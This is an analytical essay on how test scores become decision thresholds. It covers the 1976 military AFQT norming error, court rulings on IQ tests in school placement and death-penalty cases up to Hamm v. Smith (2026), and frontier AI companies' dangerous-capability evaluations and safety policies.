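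Neither result isolates the effect of military service, because some of the later difference may have existed before the men enlisted. About 45% of them had been unemployed when they joined, and a man with the same score but a steady job had less reason to enlist. Still, the follow-up's only support for McNamara's hope of lasting gains came from the veterans' own opinions. Half of them said the military had helped them in life, and 14% said it had hurt them.

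McNamara's claim about the test also remained partly unresolved. Low scorers did worse than high scorers on almost every measure, so the test was not missing large numbers of talented men. Researchers would have had to compare poor and better-off men with the same score to find out whether the test underestimated poor men in particular.

### How the 1976 table went wrong

From the early 1970s each service estimated AFQT scores from its own tests. In May 1974 the Defense Department decided that all the services should use one battery, and its officials wanted it ready within about 16 months. The Navy asked for more time to check that the new tests predicted success in its schools. William Brehm, the assistant secretary in charge, wrote "OK, but I don't like the delay" when a subordinate proposed a one-month delay.

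The new forms, ASVAB 6 and 7, contained different questions from the old tests, so researchers had to link raw scores on them to the old scale. Mayberry and Hiatt (1992), in *Computing AFQT Scores From Historical Data*, explain the usual method, which treats two scores as equal if the same share of a group falls below them. If 30% of a group score below 40 on the old test, and 30% of the same group score below 45 on the new one, a 45 on the new test gets the percentile that a 40 had on the old.

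Now suppose the examiners stop the group too early on the new test, so that 30% score below 38. The table will assign that same percentile to a score of 38. An applicant who later takes the test with the full time needs only 38 points to reach that percentile, when he should have needed 45.

In October 1975, applicants at 29 entrance stations and recruits at Air Force and Navy training centres took both the new battery and an older test. The analysts worked in a hurry and with small samples, only 460 people for form 7. Army researchers later noticed unusually high correlations between some of the new subtests, which could mean that examiners had allowed too little time. Applicants may also have tried less hard on the new test, because only the old one counted towards enlistment. Either problem would have lowered raw scores on the new test and made the conversion table too generous.

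The services began using the table on 1 January 1976. It overstated low scorers' results by 15 to 17 percentile points, according to *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery*, an account by CNA, the research organisation that did most to expose the error. A recruit the table placed at the 31st percentile, the bottom of Category III, belonged at about the 15th. A recruit it placed at the 25th belonged at about the 9th, which is in Category V.

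### Why the correction took more than four years

Within months, by April 1976, the committee in charge of the battery knew that the services were reporting too many recruits in Categories I and II. In July, CNA's analysts, who had data on 3,300 Marine recruits, told the committee that the table gave scores that were too high across the whole scale. The other services accepted this only for the top half. The committee agreed on a new table that raised the scores required for Categories I and II and left the lower half almost unchanged.

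The committee trusted the lower half of the table because the reported number of recruits in Category IV had not risen. That was a weak check, since the reports relied on the same table. A table can move some people from Category IV up to Category III, and others from Category V up to Category IV, without changing the number in Category IV.

Two services acted on their doubts. The Marine Corps raised its pass marks on another part of the battery in November 1976 and so accepted fewer low scorers. The Navy changed its screening in April 1977 but kept reporting recruits' scores to the Defense Department on the official scale. The senior committee that could have forced a decision did not meet between August 1975 and August 1978.

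In 1979 William Sims of CNA gave Marine recruits both the new ASVAB and an AFQT from 1960, and found the large error at the bottom of the scale. The committee saw no obvious flaw in his work, but wanted other researchers to repeat the study because the error was so big. It had reason to be cautious, because some recruiters were coaching applicants on the ASVAB. Coaching would raise scores on the new test but not on the old one, so a correct conversion table would look too generous. An Army study of more than 10,000 applicants found a smaller but still serious error. The Defense Department then commissioned a further study of high school pupils, who had not been coached.

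A correction would also have left the services with fewer recruits. A Navy memo of July 1976 includes a column of scores that "would probably be acceptable to Army policy maker". The committee did not adopt those scores, and Louis Ruberton, the Army official on the committee, denied in 1980 that the supply of men had influenced the decision. But his denial appears in the history by Fischl and colleagues, which twelve current and former committee members, including Ruberton, wrote in eight days. The history records in detail who knew what and when, but it is poor evidence of its writers' motives.

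The Defense Department told Congress about the problem in February and March 1980 and introduced new test forms with a corrected scale that October. The Army had reported that 9% of its 1979 recruits were in Category IV, but the corrected figure was 46%. Estimates of how many people the services mistakenly admitted over the whole period range from about 360,000 (CNA) to 423,590 (cited by Warne).

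Congress responded by limiting the share of low scorers. The United States Code's *Limitation on enlistment and induction of persons* (2024) records that from October 1980 no more than 25% of recruits could come from Category IV, and the limit fell to 20% two years later. In 1981 Congress also required recruits who had not finished high school to score, generally, at least 31.

These limits are percentiles, so their meaning depends on the reference group. In 1984 the services changed that group from the servicemen of 1944 to a national sample of young men and women tested in 1980. The new group's median score was four raw points higher, so a recruit needed four more points to reach the 50th percentile.

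### What the scores predicted

The norming error hardly affected how recruits ranked against each other. A man with more raw points still got a higher percentile, so his score predicted his performance relative to other recruits about as well as it would have with the right table. The check that the Navy had wanted in 1975 would therefore not have caught the error, because a test can predict well and still let in the wrong number of people if its scale is wrong.

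That raised the question of how well the AFQT predicted. The services had usually checked it against grades in their training schools. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) explains that this comparison was no longer a convincing defence of the test after the norming error. School grades came mainly from written tests, and people who do well on one written test tend to do well on another, whether or not they can do a job such as repairing a truck.

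The services therefore ran the Job Performance Measurement Project during the 1980s. It relied mainly on hands-on tests, in which service members carried out tasks from their own jobs while an observer scored each step. These tests measured job performance directly, but they were slow and expensive.

AFQT scores typically correlated about 0.4 with hands-on performance, after a correction for the services having turned away the lowest scorers. If both follow the bell curve, about two thirds of people who score one standard deviation above average on the AFQT will do better than average on the job, compared with one third of those who score one standard deviation below. A correlation of this size is useful to an employer that hires hundreds of thousands of people, though many individuals will be exceptions.

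The correlation also depended on which part of the job the researchers measured. In the Army's share of the project, general ability correlated about 0.6 with how well soldiers handled the technical core of their jobs, partly because the measure of performance included written tests of job knowledge. General ability correlated less than 0.2 with personal discipline.

The evidence for the AFQT is therefore much better than Brigham's evidence for his claims about immigrants. It supports a narrower claim, that higher scorers will on average do military jobs better. *Appropriate Use of Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) Scores* (2026), from the Defense Department's Office of People Analytics, approves three uses of the scores: selecting recruits, assigning them to jobs and helping students explore careers. It warns against comparing schools or states by their scores, because the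 people who choose to take the test are not a representative sample of their school or state.

Performance rises gradually with the score, with no jump at the 10th or the 31st percentile, so the correlations do not show where the cut-off should be. A higher cut-off gives the services better performers, but they have to spend more on recruiting or leave posts empty. Congress has repeatedly changed its position on this trade-off. In December 2023 it cut the limit on Category IV from 20% of recruits to 4%, but let the secretary of defense raise it back to 20% for any service that asks.

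## Courts on what IQ scores prove, 1971 to 2026

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements shut out Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers. Yet white employees who did not meet the requirements, but had got these jobs earlier, were doing the work satisfactorily. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not use a requirement with this effect, even without intending to discriminate, unless the requirement had "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". Such an employer needed the kind of evidence that the military later collected with its hands-on tests.

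### The California case

In the same year, lawyers for Black children in San Francisco sued over California's classes for the "educable mentally retarded" (EMR). These classes taught practical skills with little academic work, and few children ever left them. From 1970, state law allowed placement only if a child scored at least two standard deviations below average on an IQ test (about 70 or lower) and a psychologist confirmed the result with other evidence.

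In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), Judge Robert Peckham of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Black children made up about 10% of California's pupils but 25% of those in classes for the "educable mentally retarded" (EMR). In Los Angeles, 1.25% of Black pupils were in such classes, compared with 0.30% of other pupils.

The expert witnesses agreed on more than Peckham had expected. All but one of the state's experts accepted that nobody could measure innate intelligence. Both sides also accepted that Black children averaged 88 on the Wechsler test for children and white children averaged 103, but they disagreed about the reasons for the gap.

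The plaintiffs' witnesses blamed the tests. Publishers originally standardised them on white children, and David Wechsler wrote in 1944 that his norms could not be used for Black Americans. In the 1970s the publishers added Black children to the reference groups but changed few of the questions. In a study of 4,000 children, the gap between Black and white children was about 12 IQ points on vocabulary but only 2 on a number-coding task. One question asked what a child should do if a smaller child started a fight. Black six- and seven-year-olds got it wrong more than twice as often as white children of that age.

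Peckham concluded that the tests were culturally biased. He reasoned in part that an unbiased test of ability "should yield the same pattern of scores" in different groups. That assumes the groups do not differ in the ability the test measures, which is unlikely if one group has had worse schooling. The vocabulary results and the question about fighting were stronger evidence of bias, though neither showed how many points bias took off a child's score.

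His argument about the use of the scores was stronger. He took from *Griggs* the rule that whoever uses a test with unequal effects must justify it, but he thought schools needed a different justification from employers. An employer can turn away someone who will probably do the job badly, but a school has to teach the children it gets, so a prediction of poor marks is no reason to stop teaching a child academic subjects. The state therefore had to show that low scores identified Black children who could not benefit from ordinary classes even with extra help, and it had no study that showed this.

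Peckham also found that the tests predicted school marks less well for Black children. In one study, IQ correlated 0.14 with marks among 201 Black pupils and 0.25 among 430 white pupils. A difference that size could easily arise by chance in samples that small (p ≈ 0.18). In another study, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.46. Robert Thorndike, a psychologist who testified for the state, said that the tests predicted Black children's academic achievement nearly as well as white children's, and that the small difference arose partly because Black children's scores varied less. Even a real difference in correlation would show only that the scores were a less accurate guide to Black children's marks, not that the scores were too low.

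The two sides also disagreed about how much the scores had influenced placement. State investigators examined 47 pupils' files in San Francisco. An IQ score appeared in 46, but only 23 contained a request for information about how the child coped with daily life. That suggests schools relied heavily on the score once a child had been tested. But IQ alone cannot explain who was placed. If Black children's scores averaged 88 with the usual spread, more than a tenth would fall below 70, many times the share placed in EMR classes. Most low scorers stayed in ordinary classes, so placement depended a great deal on which children teachers referred for testing.

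Peckham ruled in October 1979 that California had broken federal civil rights and disability laws as well as the state and federal constitutions. He barred schools from using IQ tests without his approval to place Black children in EMR classes, and ordered them to reassess every Black child already there.

### The Chicago case

The following July, a federal judge in Chicago, John Grady, reached the opposite result in *PASE v. Hannon* (1980). Black children were about 62% of the city's pupils and 82% of those in its classes for the "educable mentally handicapped". Black pupils were therefore about 2.8 times as likely as other pupils to be in these classes, close to the figure of about three times in California.

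Leon Kamin, who had exposed Burt's suspicious correlations, and the psychologist George Albee testified for the children in both cases. Grady thought that their general arguments about Black culture did not fit most of the questions on the tests, and he criticised Peckham for saying little about the questions themselves. So he went through the two Wechsler tests and the Stanford-Binet item by item, printed the questions and their accepted answers in his ruling, and decided for himself whether each was biased. He found eight biased or suspect items on the Wechsler tests and one on the Stanford-Binet. They included the question about fighting a smaller child and one about the colour of rubies.

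Grady concluded that nine items were too few to matter much. He stressed that a low score alone did not put a child in a special class, because teachers, psychologists and a staff conference all considered the case. A psychologist could also discount a doubtful answer. He held that the plaintiffs had not proved the tests unfair when schools used them this way.

Printing the questions let readers check his judgements, but reading a question is a poor way to find out whether it is biased. Finding bias requires comparing how people from each group with the same total score answered each item, as was also true of the Army's Beta test. Peckham had also wanted more information about the questions, but the testing companies had not systematically analysed how Black and white children did on each one.

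The lack of this evidence hurt whichever side had the burden of proof, which was the state in California and the children in Chicago. Peckham wanted proof that the scores identified children who belonged in a separate class, while Grady mainly wanted to know whether the test questions were fair. A test with no unfair questions could still fail Peckham's requirement. Chicago later stopped using IQ tests for these placements anyway, so no higher court had to choose between the two approaches.

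### Placements after California's ban

Well before his final ruling, Peckham stopped most IQ testing of Black children for EMR placement with two temporary orders, the first for San Francisco in 1972 and the second for the whole state in December 1974. In January 1975 the state suspended the tests for all children. The state's enrolment figures cover the period from before these orders to two years after the statewide order. The last column is calculated from the other two.

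| School year | Pupils in EMR classes | Share who were Black | Black pupils (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 57,148 | 25.5% | 14,600 |
| 1972–73 | 33,091 | 25.0% | 8,300 |
| 1974–75 | 28,136 | 22.6% | 6,400 |
| 1976–77 | 19,289 | 25.4% | 4,900 |

The number of Black children in these classes fell by about two thirds, but most of the fall came before the statewide ban. In 1970 the legislature lowered the maximum IQ for placement to about 70, from between 75 and 85 depending on the district, and required schools to retest pupils already in the classes. Lowering the cut-off probably kept more Black children out of EMR classes than banning the test did. Federal figures for 1976–77 give a Black share of only 17%, but also a larger total, so the number of Black pupils is similar, at about 4,500.

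New placements are a better guide to the effect of the ban, because many of the children in the table had been in the classes for years. In 20 districts with about 80% of the state's Black pupils, the Black share of new placements fell from 50% in 1973–74 to 46% in 1976–77. In Los Angeles, which made more placements than any other district, it hardly changed. Peckham thought the fall was consistent with the tests having contributed to the problem. But such a small fall also suggests that most of the disparity had other causes, such as teachers' referrals, or that whatever replaced the tests had similar effects. Peckham wrote that nobody appeared to have validated the alternatives.

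The federal appeals court upheld the ban in 1984 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Larry P. v. Riles*). It relied on the federal statutes and reversed Peckham's finding that the state had discriminated on purpose. One expert told Education Week (1984) that the decision did not settle how schools could use tests. The expert said the Supreme Court might take up the matter later in the decade, but it never did.

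In 1986 Peckham extended the ban to all Black pupils referred for special education, except candidates for gifted programmes. According to Education Week (1992), Black parents sued over the extension in 1988. Schools commonly identified learning disabilities by comparing a child's IQ with the child's achievement, so a ban meant to protect Black children also denied them a test that other families could request. Peckham lifted the extension in 1992. The 1977 trial had examined the tests only as a way of choosing children for EMR classes and offered little evidence about other uses.

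The 1979 ban is still in force but now applies to little. In the California Department of Education memo *Special Education Assessment of African American Students*, Calomese (2022) explains that the EMR category no longer exists and that the court has never decided which current categories are equivalent to it. Nobody has ever used the procedure for asking the court to approve a test.

### The line at 70 in death-penalty cases

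A low IQ score could deprive a child of an education in the school cases, but it can save a defendant's life in a capital case. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that executing people with intellectual disability violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments. It left the states to define the condition, and most adopted three requirements: low intellectual functioning, usually an IQ of about 70 or less; serious difficulty coping with daily life, which clinicians call adaptive deficits; and signs of both before age 18.

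Daryl Atkins had scored 59 before his trial, while the state's psychologist thought he had at least average intelligence. He scored 74 and 76 on later tests, and in 2005 a jury found that he was not disabled.

Florida's courts would not consider other evidence of intellectual disability unless a prisoner had an IQ score of 70 or below. Freddie Lee Hall had seven admissible scores, between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that Florida could not ignore the tests' standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical distance between an observed score and a true one. When the margin of error around a score reaches 70, the prisoner must be allowed to present evidence of adaptive deficits. The Court also noted that several similar scores are not conclusive, because all the tests may share the same flaw.

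*Moore v. Texas* (2017) concerned Bobby Moore, whose IQ score of 74 had a range of 69 to 79. The Texas court had disregarded the lower end of this range because Moore had probably been depressed and made little effort on the test. The Supreme Court said that such details could not narrow the test's margin of error. It was right about the margin, which covers random variation between sittings. But if depression did lower Moore's score, the whole range was too low, and the Court's rule left no way to account for that. The Court also rejected the list of questions Texas judges used to assess prisoners' daily functioning, because it relied on popular stereotypes of disability. States kept some freedom to define intellectual disability, but they could not disregard current clinical standards.

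### Scores from old norms

*Hall* covers random error, but a score can also be wrong because the test's norms are out of date. Average performance on IQ tests in the United States rose by about 0.3 points a year through much of the twentieth century, a rise known as the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. As a result, people get higher IQs on an old test than on a new one. The military had a similar difficulty when it compared recruits in the 1970s with the servicemen of 1944.

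Suppose a publisher normed a test in 1978 and a prisoner took it in 1998, when an average person would have scored about 106 on it. If the prisoner scored 75, subtracting the extra six points gives 69, which moves him from above the cutoff to below it.

Defence lawyers argue that courts should make this correction because the definition of disability compares people with their contemporaries, and because whether a man may be executed should not depend on how old his test was. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), which publishes one of the main diagnostic manuals, supports the correction. Prosecutors reply that 0.3 points a year is an average over many people and tests, that the rise may be different among low scorers, and that psychologists do not usually adjust scores in ordinary practice.

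Both arguments have some force. In the example, a rate of 0.2 points a year would give a corrected score of 71 instead of 69. But making no correction means assuming a rate of zero, which is a worse estimate than either. Giving the prisoner a new test only partly avoids the problem. The disability must have begun before he was 18, so courts also rely on tests he took at school, which he cannot retake.

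Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether to adjust IQ scores. The court covering Virginia told a trial judge in 2005 to consider the evidence. The court covering Alabama lets trial judges decide whether to adjust a score, while the court covering Texas has declined to accept the correction. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

### Five scores for one man

Joseph Smith, who murdered a man in Alabama in 1997, took five IQ tests over about 35 years and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Alabama law required him to show that he probably had "significantly subaverage intellectual functioning (an IQ of 70 or below)". A federal trial judge called it a close case, considered how Smith had coped with daily life, and found in 2021 that he was intellectually disabled and could not be executed.

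The appeals court agreed. It first reasoned that Smith's lowest score, 72, could mean an IQ of 69, and that this possibility was enough to meet the requirement of low intellectual functioning. When the Supreme Court asked for clarification, the appeals court said it had weighed all the scores and the expert evidence together. The Supreme Court then took the case to decide how courts should combine several scores.

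The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* on 21 May 2026 without deciding how courts should treat several IQ scores. The decision consists of a one-line dismissal and separate opinions by individual justices. Such a dismissal means that the Court should not have agreed to hear the case. The Court did not publish a vote, but The New Republic infers from the separate opinions that it was five to four. The ruling that spared Smith from execution stands. Other courts must still follow *Hall* and *Moore*, but *Hamm* requires nothing new of them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* lists the treatment of several scores as an open question.

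The choice of method makes a large difference to the figure for Smith:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Median | 74 |
| Composite | about 73 |
| One SEM below the lowest score | 69 |

A composite treats the five tests as one long test with its own norms. Scoring low on all five is rarer than scoring low on one, so the composite is further from 100 than the average of the five scores. The figure of 73 is based on assumed correlations of 0.85 to 0.90 between the tests.

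Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the main dissent, was right that the last method is unsound, because the lowest of several scores is usually too low. With an SEM of 3.4 points, the lowest of five scores averages about four points below the true score. A man with a true score of 77 would typically have a lowest score of about 73, and subtracting one SEM would reduce that to about 70.

Alito then made the opposite mistake. He argued that courts should, if anything, give more weight to the higher scores, because anxiety and lack of effort can lower a score and there is "no reason why" a test would overestimate someone's intelligence. But he also wrote that scores form a bell curve centred on the true score, which would make half of them overestimates. Practice and outdated norms can also raise scores. The highest of five scores averages about four points above the true score, so a man with a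 true score of 67 would typically have a highest score of about 71.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the dismissal, quoted an argument from the AAIDD that is also flawed. The association wrote that when all of a person's scores are far below 100, regression to the mean suggests that the true score is even lower. Regression to the mean actually makes the true score likely to be slightly closer to 100. The association could have made a better argument by pointing to the composite, which is lower than the average for a different reason.

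Alito recommended the composite as the most rigorous method, but it would not have clearly settled Smith's case under his own standard. He thought courts could reject a claim on the scores alone if the composite's entire margin of error was above 70. If each of Smith's tests had a reliability of 0.95, the bottom of the composite's 95% band would be within about half a point of 70, above or below it depending on the exact correlation between the tests.

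The burden of proof favoured the dissenters more. If the norms were up to date and nothing else were known about Smith, the chance that his true score was 70 or below would be less than one in ten, so he could win only if other evidence counted. Alito objected that the trial judge had used facts such as Smith's trouble with buying groceries to lower the estimate of his IQ. Such facts are poor evidence of what a man would score on a test, but reasonable evidence of whether he is disabled. Sotomayor thought the judge had used them to decide whether Smith was disabled, and that no single score or formula had to settle that question.

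### The case for a fixed line

Alabama and its supporters wanted IQ scores to be able to settle a case because outcomes are otherwise unpredictable. The trial judge acknowledged that the result in Smith's case depended largely on which expert the court believed. Another judge might have believed the other expert. Alito argued that *Atkins* had created a rule for a whole category of people so that courts would not have to judge each defendant's abilities individually. He added that how well a man shops or cooks has little to do with how much punishment he deserves.

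States also worry about manipulation, because a prisoner who knows that a low score could save his life has a strong reason to answer badly, and relatives who describe his childhood have a similar reason to exaggerate his difficulties. This doesn't seem to have happened with Smith's scores. He scored 75 and 74 at school, long before the murder, and the state's expert scored him at 74 decades later.

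The American Psychological Association and the AAIDD replied that clinicians do not diagnose disability from IQ alone. Someone with an IQ slightly above 70 may cope no better than someone with a lower score, so a clinician has to examine what the person actually does. They also said that the profession does not require any one way of combining scores, so a court that chose one formula would not be following medical practice.

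A fixed line would make decisions more consistent once a court had settled on a number, but experts would still argue about which tests were valid, whether to correct for old norms and which method in the table to use. The line also cannot show which error is worse. In *Hall*, the Court objected to an "unacceptable risk" of executing people with intellectual disability, so it let more borderline prisoners present further evidence, even though some who were not disabled might then escape execution.

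Disability advocates feared that a narrower definition would affect more than criminal law. A lawyer at the Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law, quoted in Disability Scoop's *Supreme Court Punts On Deciding How Intellectual Disability Is Defined* (2026), warned that officials could have used such a definition to restrict who qualifies for services.

Agreement between experts does not always protect a prisoner either. Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case*, reports that in June, a month after *Hamm*, the Court declined to hear an appeal by Victor Saldaño, even though experts for both the defence and the state had concluded that he was not eligible for execution. Texas is now likely to execute him.

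## Dangerous-capability tests as thresholds in company policies and laws, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, have promised to add safeguards when tests suggest that a model has become dangerous. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for an ability that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computers. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company policy, law or government order requires some action. The courts in the death-penalty cases had a number to argue about, but most capability thresholds are described in words, so someone has to decide whether a set of scores meets the description.

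Anthropic adopted the first of these policies in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he wanted the policies to make companies prepare early. Under a policy that classes a model with a certain ability as unsafe to train without certain protections, the company has a reason to get those protections ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies' policies, eight of which describe conditions for halting development.

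### How developers test for dangerous abilities

Knowledge questions are the cheapest tests to run because a computer can usually mark the answers. The biological evaluations in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cover five stages of making and using a weapon, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. A good score shows that a model has specialist knowledge, but not that a beginner could use it, because a beginner may not notice what has gone wrong in an experiment or know how to describe the problem.

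In simulated tasks, the model operates software or attacks a practice computer, for example. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model and judge how good the help is. In a controlled uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, and the difference in their results is the uplift. These trials come closest to measuring what most biological thresholds describe, but they are slow and expensive, and participants have to stop at a written plan or a harmless laboratory exercise.

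For each automated test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that would suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal committee can then ask for more expensive "deep dives", such as red-teaming or laboratory studies. The weakness is that a model with low scores on the automated tests may never undergo these better tests.

OpenAI tested the cybersecurity abilities of its model Astra in several stages in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a standard test of exploiting known software flaws. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and some of the flaws might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model and used two previously unreported flaws.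 Experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found more unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

That last result required little inference, because the model did nearly what the threshold describes. The test resembled the military's hands-on job tests. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so biological evaluations have to rely on something closer to the military's earlier written tests.

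### From a test score to a required action

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. Going from this score to a decision to restrict the model requires four further inferences.

| Inference | What the company concludes | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| From score to capability | The model can solve laboratory problems it has not seen before | Whether the questions are representative, and whether testers brought out the model's best performance |
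| From capability to uplift | A real attacker would get further with the model than without it | Which attackers to consider, and what help they would have otherwise |
| From uplift to expected harm | More attacks would succeed | How many people would try, what else would stop them, and how many people an attack would kill |
| From expected harm to action | The company should restrict the model | How much risk is acceptable, and how much legitimate users would lose |

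The companies measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compares the help a beginner gets from a model with the help available from the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, in one of its thresholds, suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed starting point works like the reference group of an old intelligence test, and it keeps the threshold from rising as each new model makes dangerous help more common. But a model can then cross the threshold while adding little to what an attacker could get from a competitor's model. All three companies allow themselves to consider competitors' models later, when they decide which safeguards are enough.

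The step from uplift to expected harm has the weakest evidence, because biological attacks are rare and people planning one keep it secret. If a model raised the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1% to 2.5%, one attempt a year would lead to one extra successful attack about every 67 years. Twenty attempts a year would lead to one about every three years, even though the model's test results would be the same.

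### The thresholds of three companies

The table summarises the main thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's framework and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's text dates from April 2025, but the company was still applying it in September 2026.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training; or replaces the rare experts needed for a novel weapon | High: meaningfully helps beginners create known threats. Critical: helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
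| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost; or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: equals a good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research | Has substantially accelerated AI progress; or could replace any of the company's AI research teams at similar cost |

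Anthropic also has a threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in important settings, and Google DeepMind has one for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds are unusual because they include expected harm, so the company has to work through the first three inferences in the earlier table to decide whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI's thresholds are mostly based only on capability or uplift. Two companies could therefore get the same test results and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

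Anthropic has had particular trouble with the threshold for AI research. It defines a doubling of the pace of progress as two years' worth of normal progress in one year, so if a measure of AI development usually grows 9-fold in a year, a doubling would mean it grew 81-fold. In July 2026 the company decided that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they greatly sped up research while something else slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The threshold is meant to identify when AI speeds up its own development, but in that case a test of what AI contributes to research would produce a different result from a measure of overall progress.

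Company executives make the final decisions. At Anthropic, they are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. The board and a trust that helps govern the company must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the chief executive or a delegate, who can also decide without it. The company's leaders appoint the group, but the board can reverse the leaders' decisions. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical outside commentary, says that the framework "relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". The same is largely true of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, since none of the three companies normally needs an outsider's agreement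 to release a model.

Companies differ more in what they do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the High level. At the Critical level it also requires them during development, and promises to halt development until it has specified them. Google DeepMind sets earlier "alert thresholds" to leave a margin for error. When a model reaches one, the company examines it more closely and may add safeguards, but it may also change the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from dangerous. Changing the threshold makes sense if the original test was too easy, but it also means that a score that triggered a response for one model may not trigger one for the next.

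Anthropic originally promised the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version replaced this commitment with a list of Anthropic's own plans and a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when the company has a clear lead over its competitors.

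Anthropic argues that if only careful companies pause, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. This is a serious objection to pausing alone. But the 2023 promise was supposed to bind the company even when keeping it put it at a disadvantage, and the new one applies mainly when competitors are behind or equally careful. The thresholds remain, but crossing one is now less likely to stop development.

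### Showing an ability and failing to rule it out

It is easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. Astra proved that it could break into a well-protected browser by doing so. If it had failed, the cause might have been poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time, rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

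Tests can also miss a capability by chance. If a model fails all 20 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries.

Testing can therefore show that the ability is present, rule it out, or do neither, and a policy needs a rule for the third case. Anthropic put the burden of proof on itself when it revised its policy in October 2024.

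The rule first made a difference in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed the company to use its ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold of giving people with basic technical training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Otherwise the model needed stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

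Anthropic described one of the tests, an uplift trial, in the system card, the technical report it published with Claude Opus 4. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

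The result was below the lower limit of 2.8, but the groups were so small that the true ratio could easily have been above it. The two limits were also based on assumptions about how often terrorists would try and succeed, while the trial compared marks on a written plan, not successful attacks. Because the comparison group scored 25%, even perfect marks with the model's help would have given a ratio of only 4, which is below the upper limit.

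Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards and said it had "not yet determined" whether the model had definitively passed the threshold, a statement quoted in the comments on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. It had begun preparing the safeguards earlier, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), although its previous model did not need them. They included automated filters to block help with weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* adds that the company had ruled out the need for stricter safeguards and might remove the new ones if later tests cleared the model.

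This was a sensible way to handle a borderline result. Like a generous cut-off for disability support, it gives some models safeguards they don't need so that fewer dangerous ones go without. The downside was fairly small here because the filters covered a narrow range of topics. It would be larger if the safeguards blocked a lot of ordinary biology, or if the policy required the company to withhold the model.

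Eight days before the release, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated employees trying to steal the model. The company reasoned that the main biological threat came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, a threat that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect. That is plausible, but the same company ran the tests, interpreted the results and revised the safeguards they would trigger.

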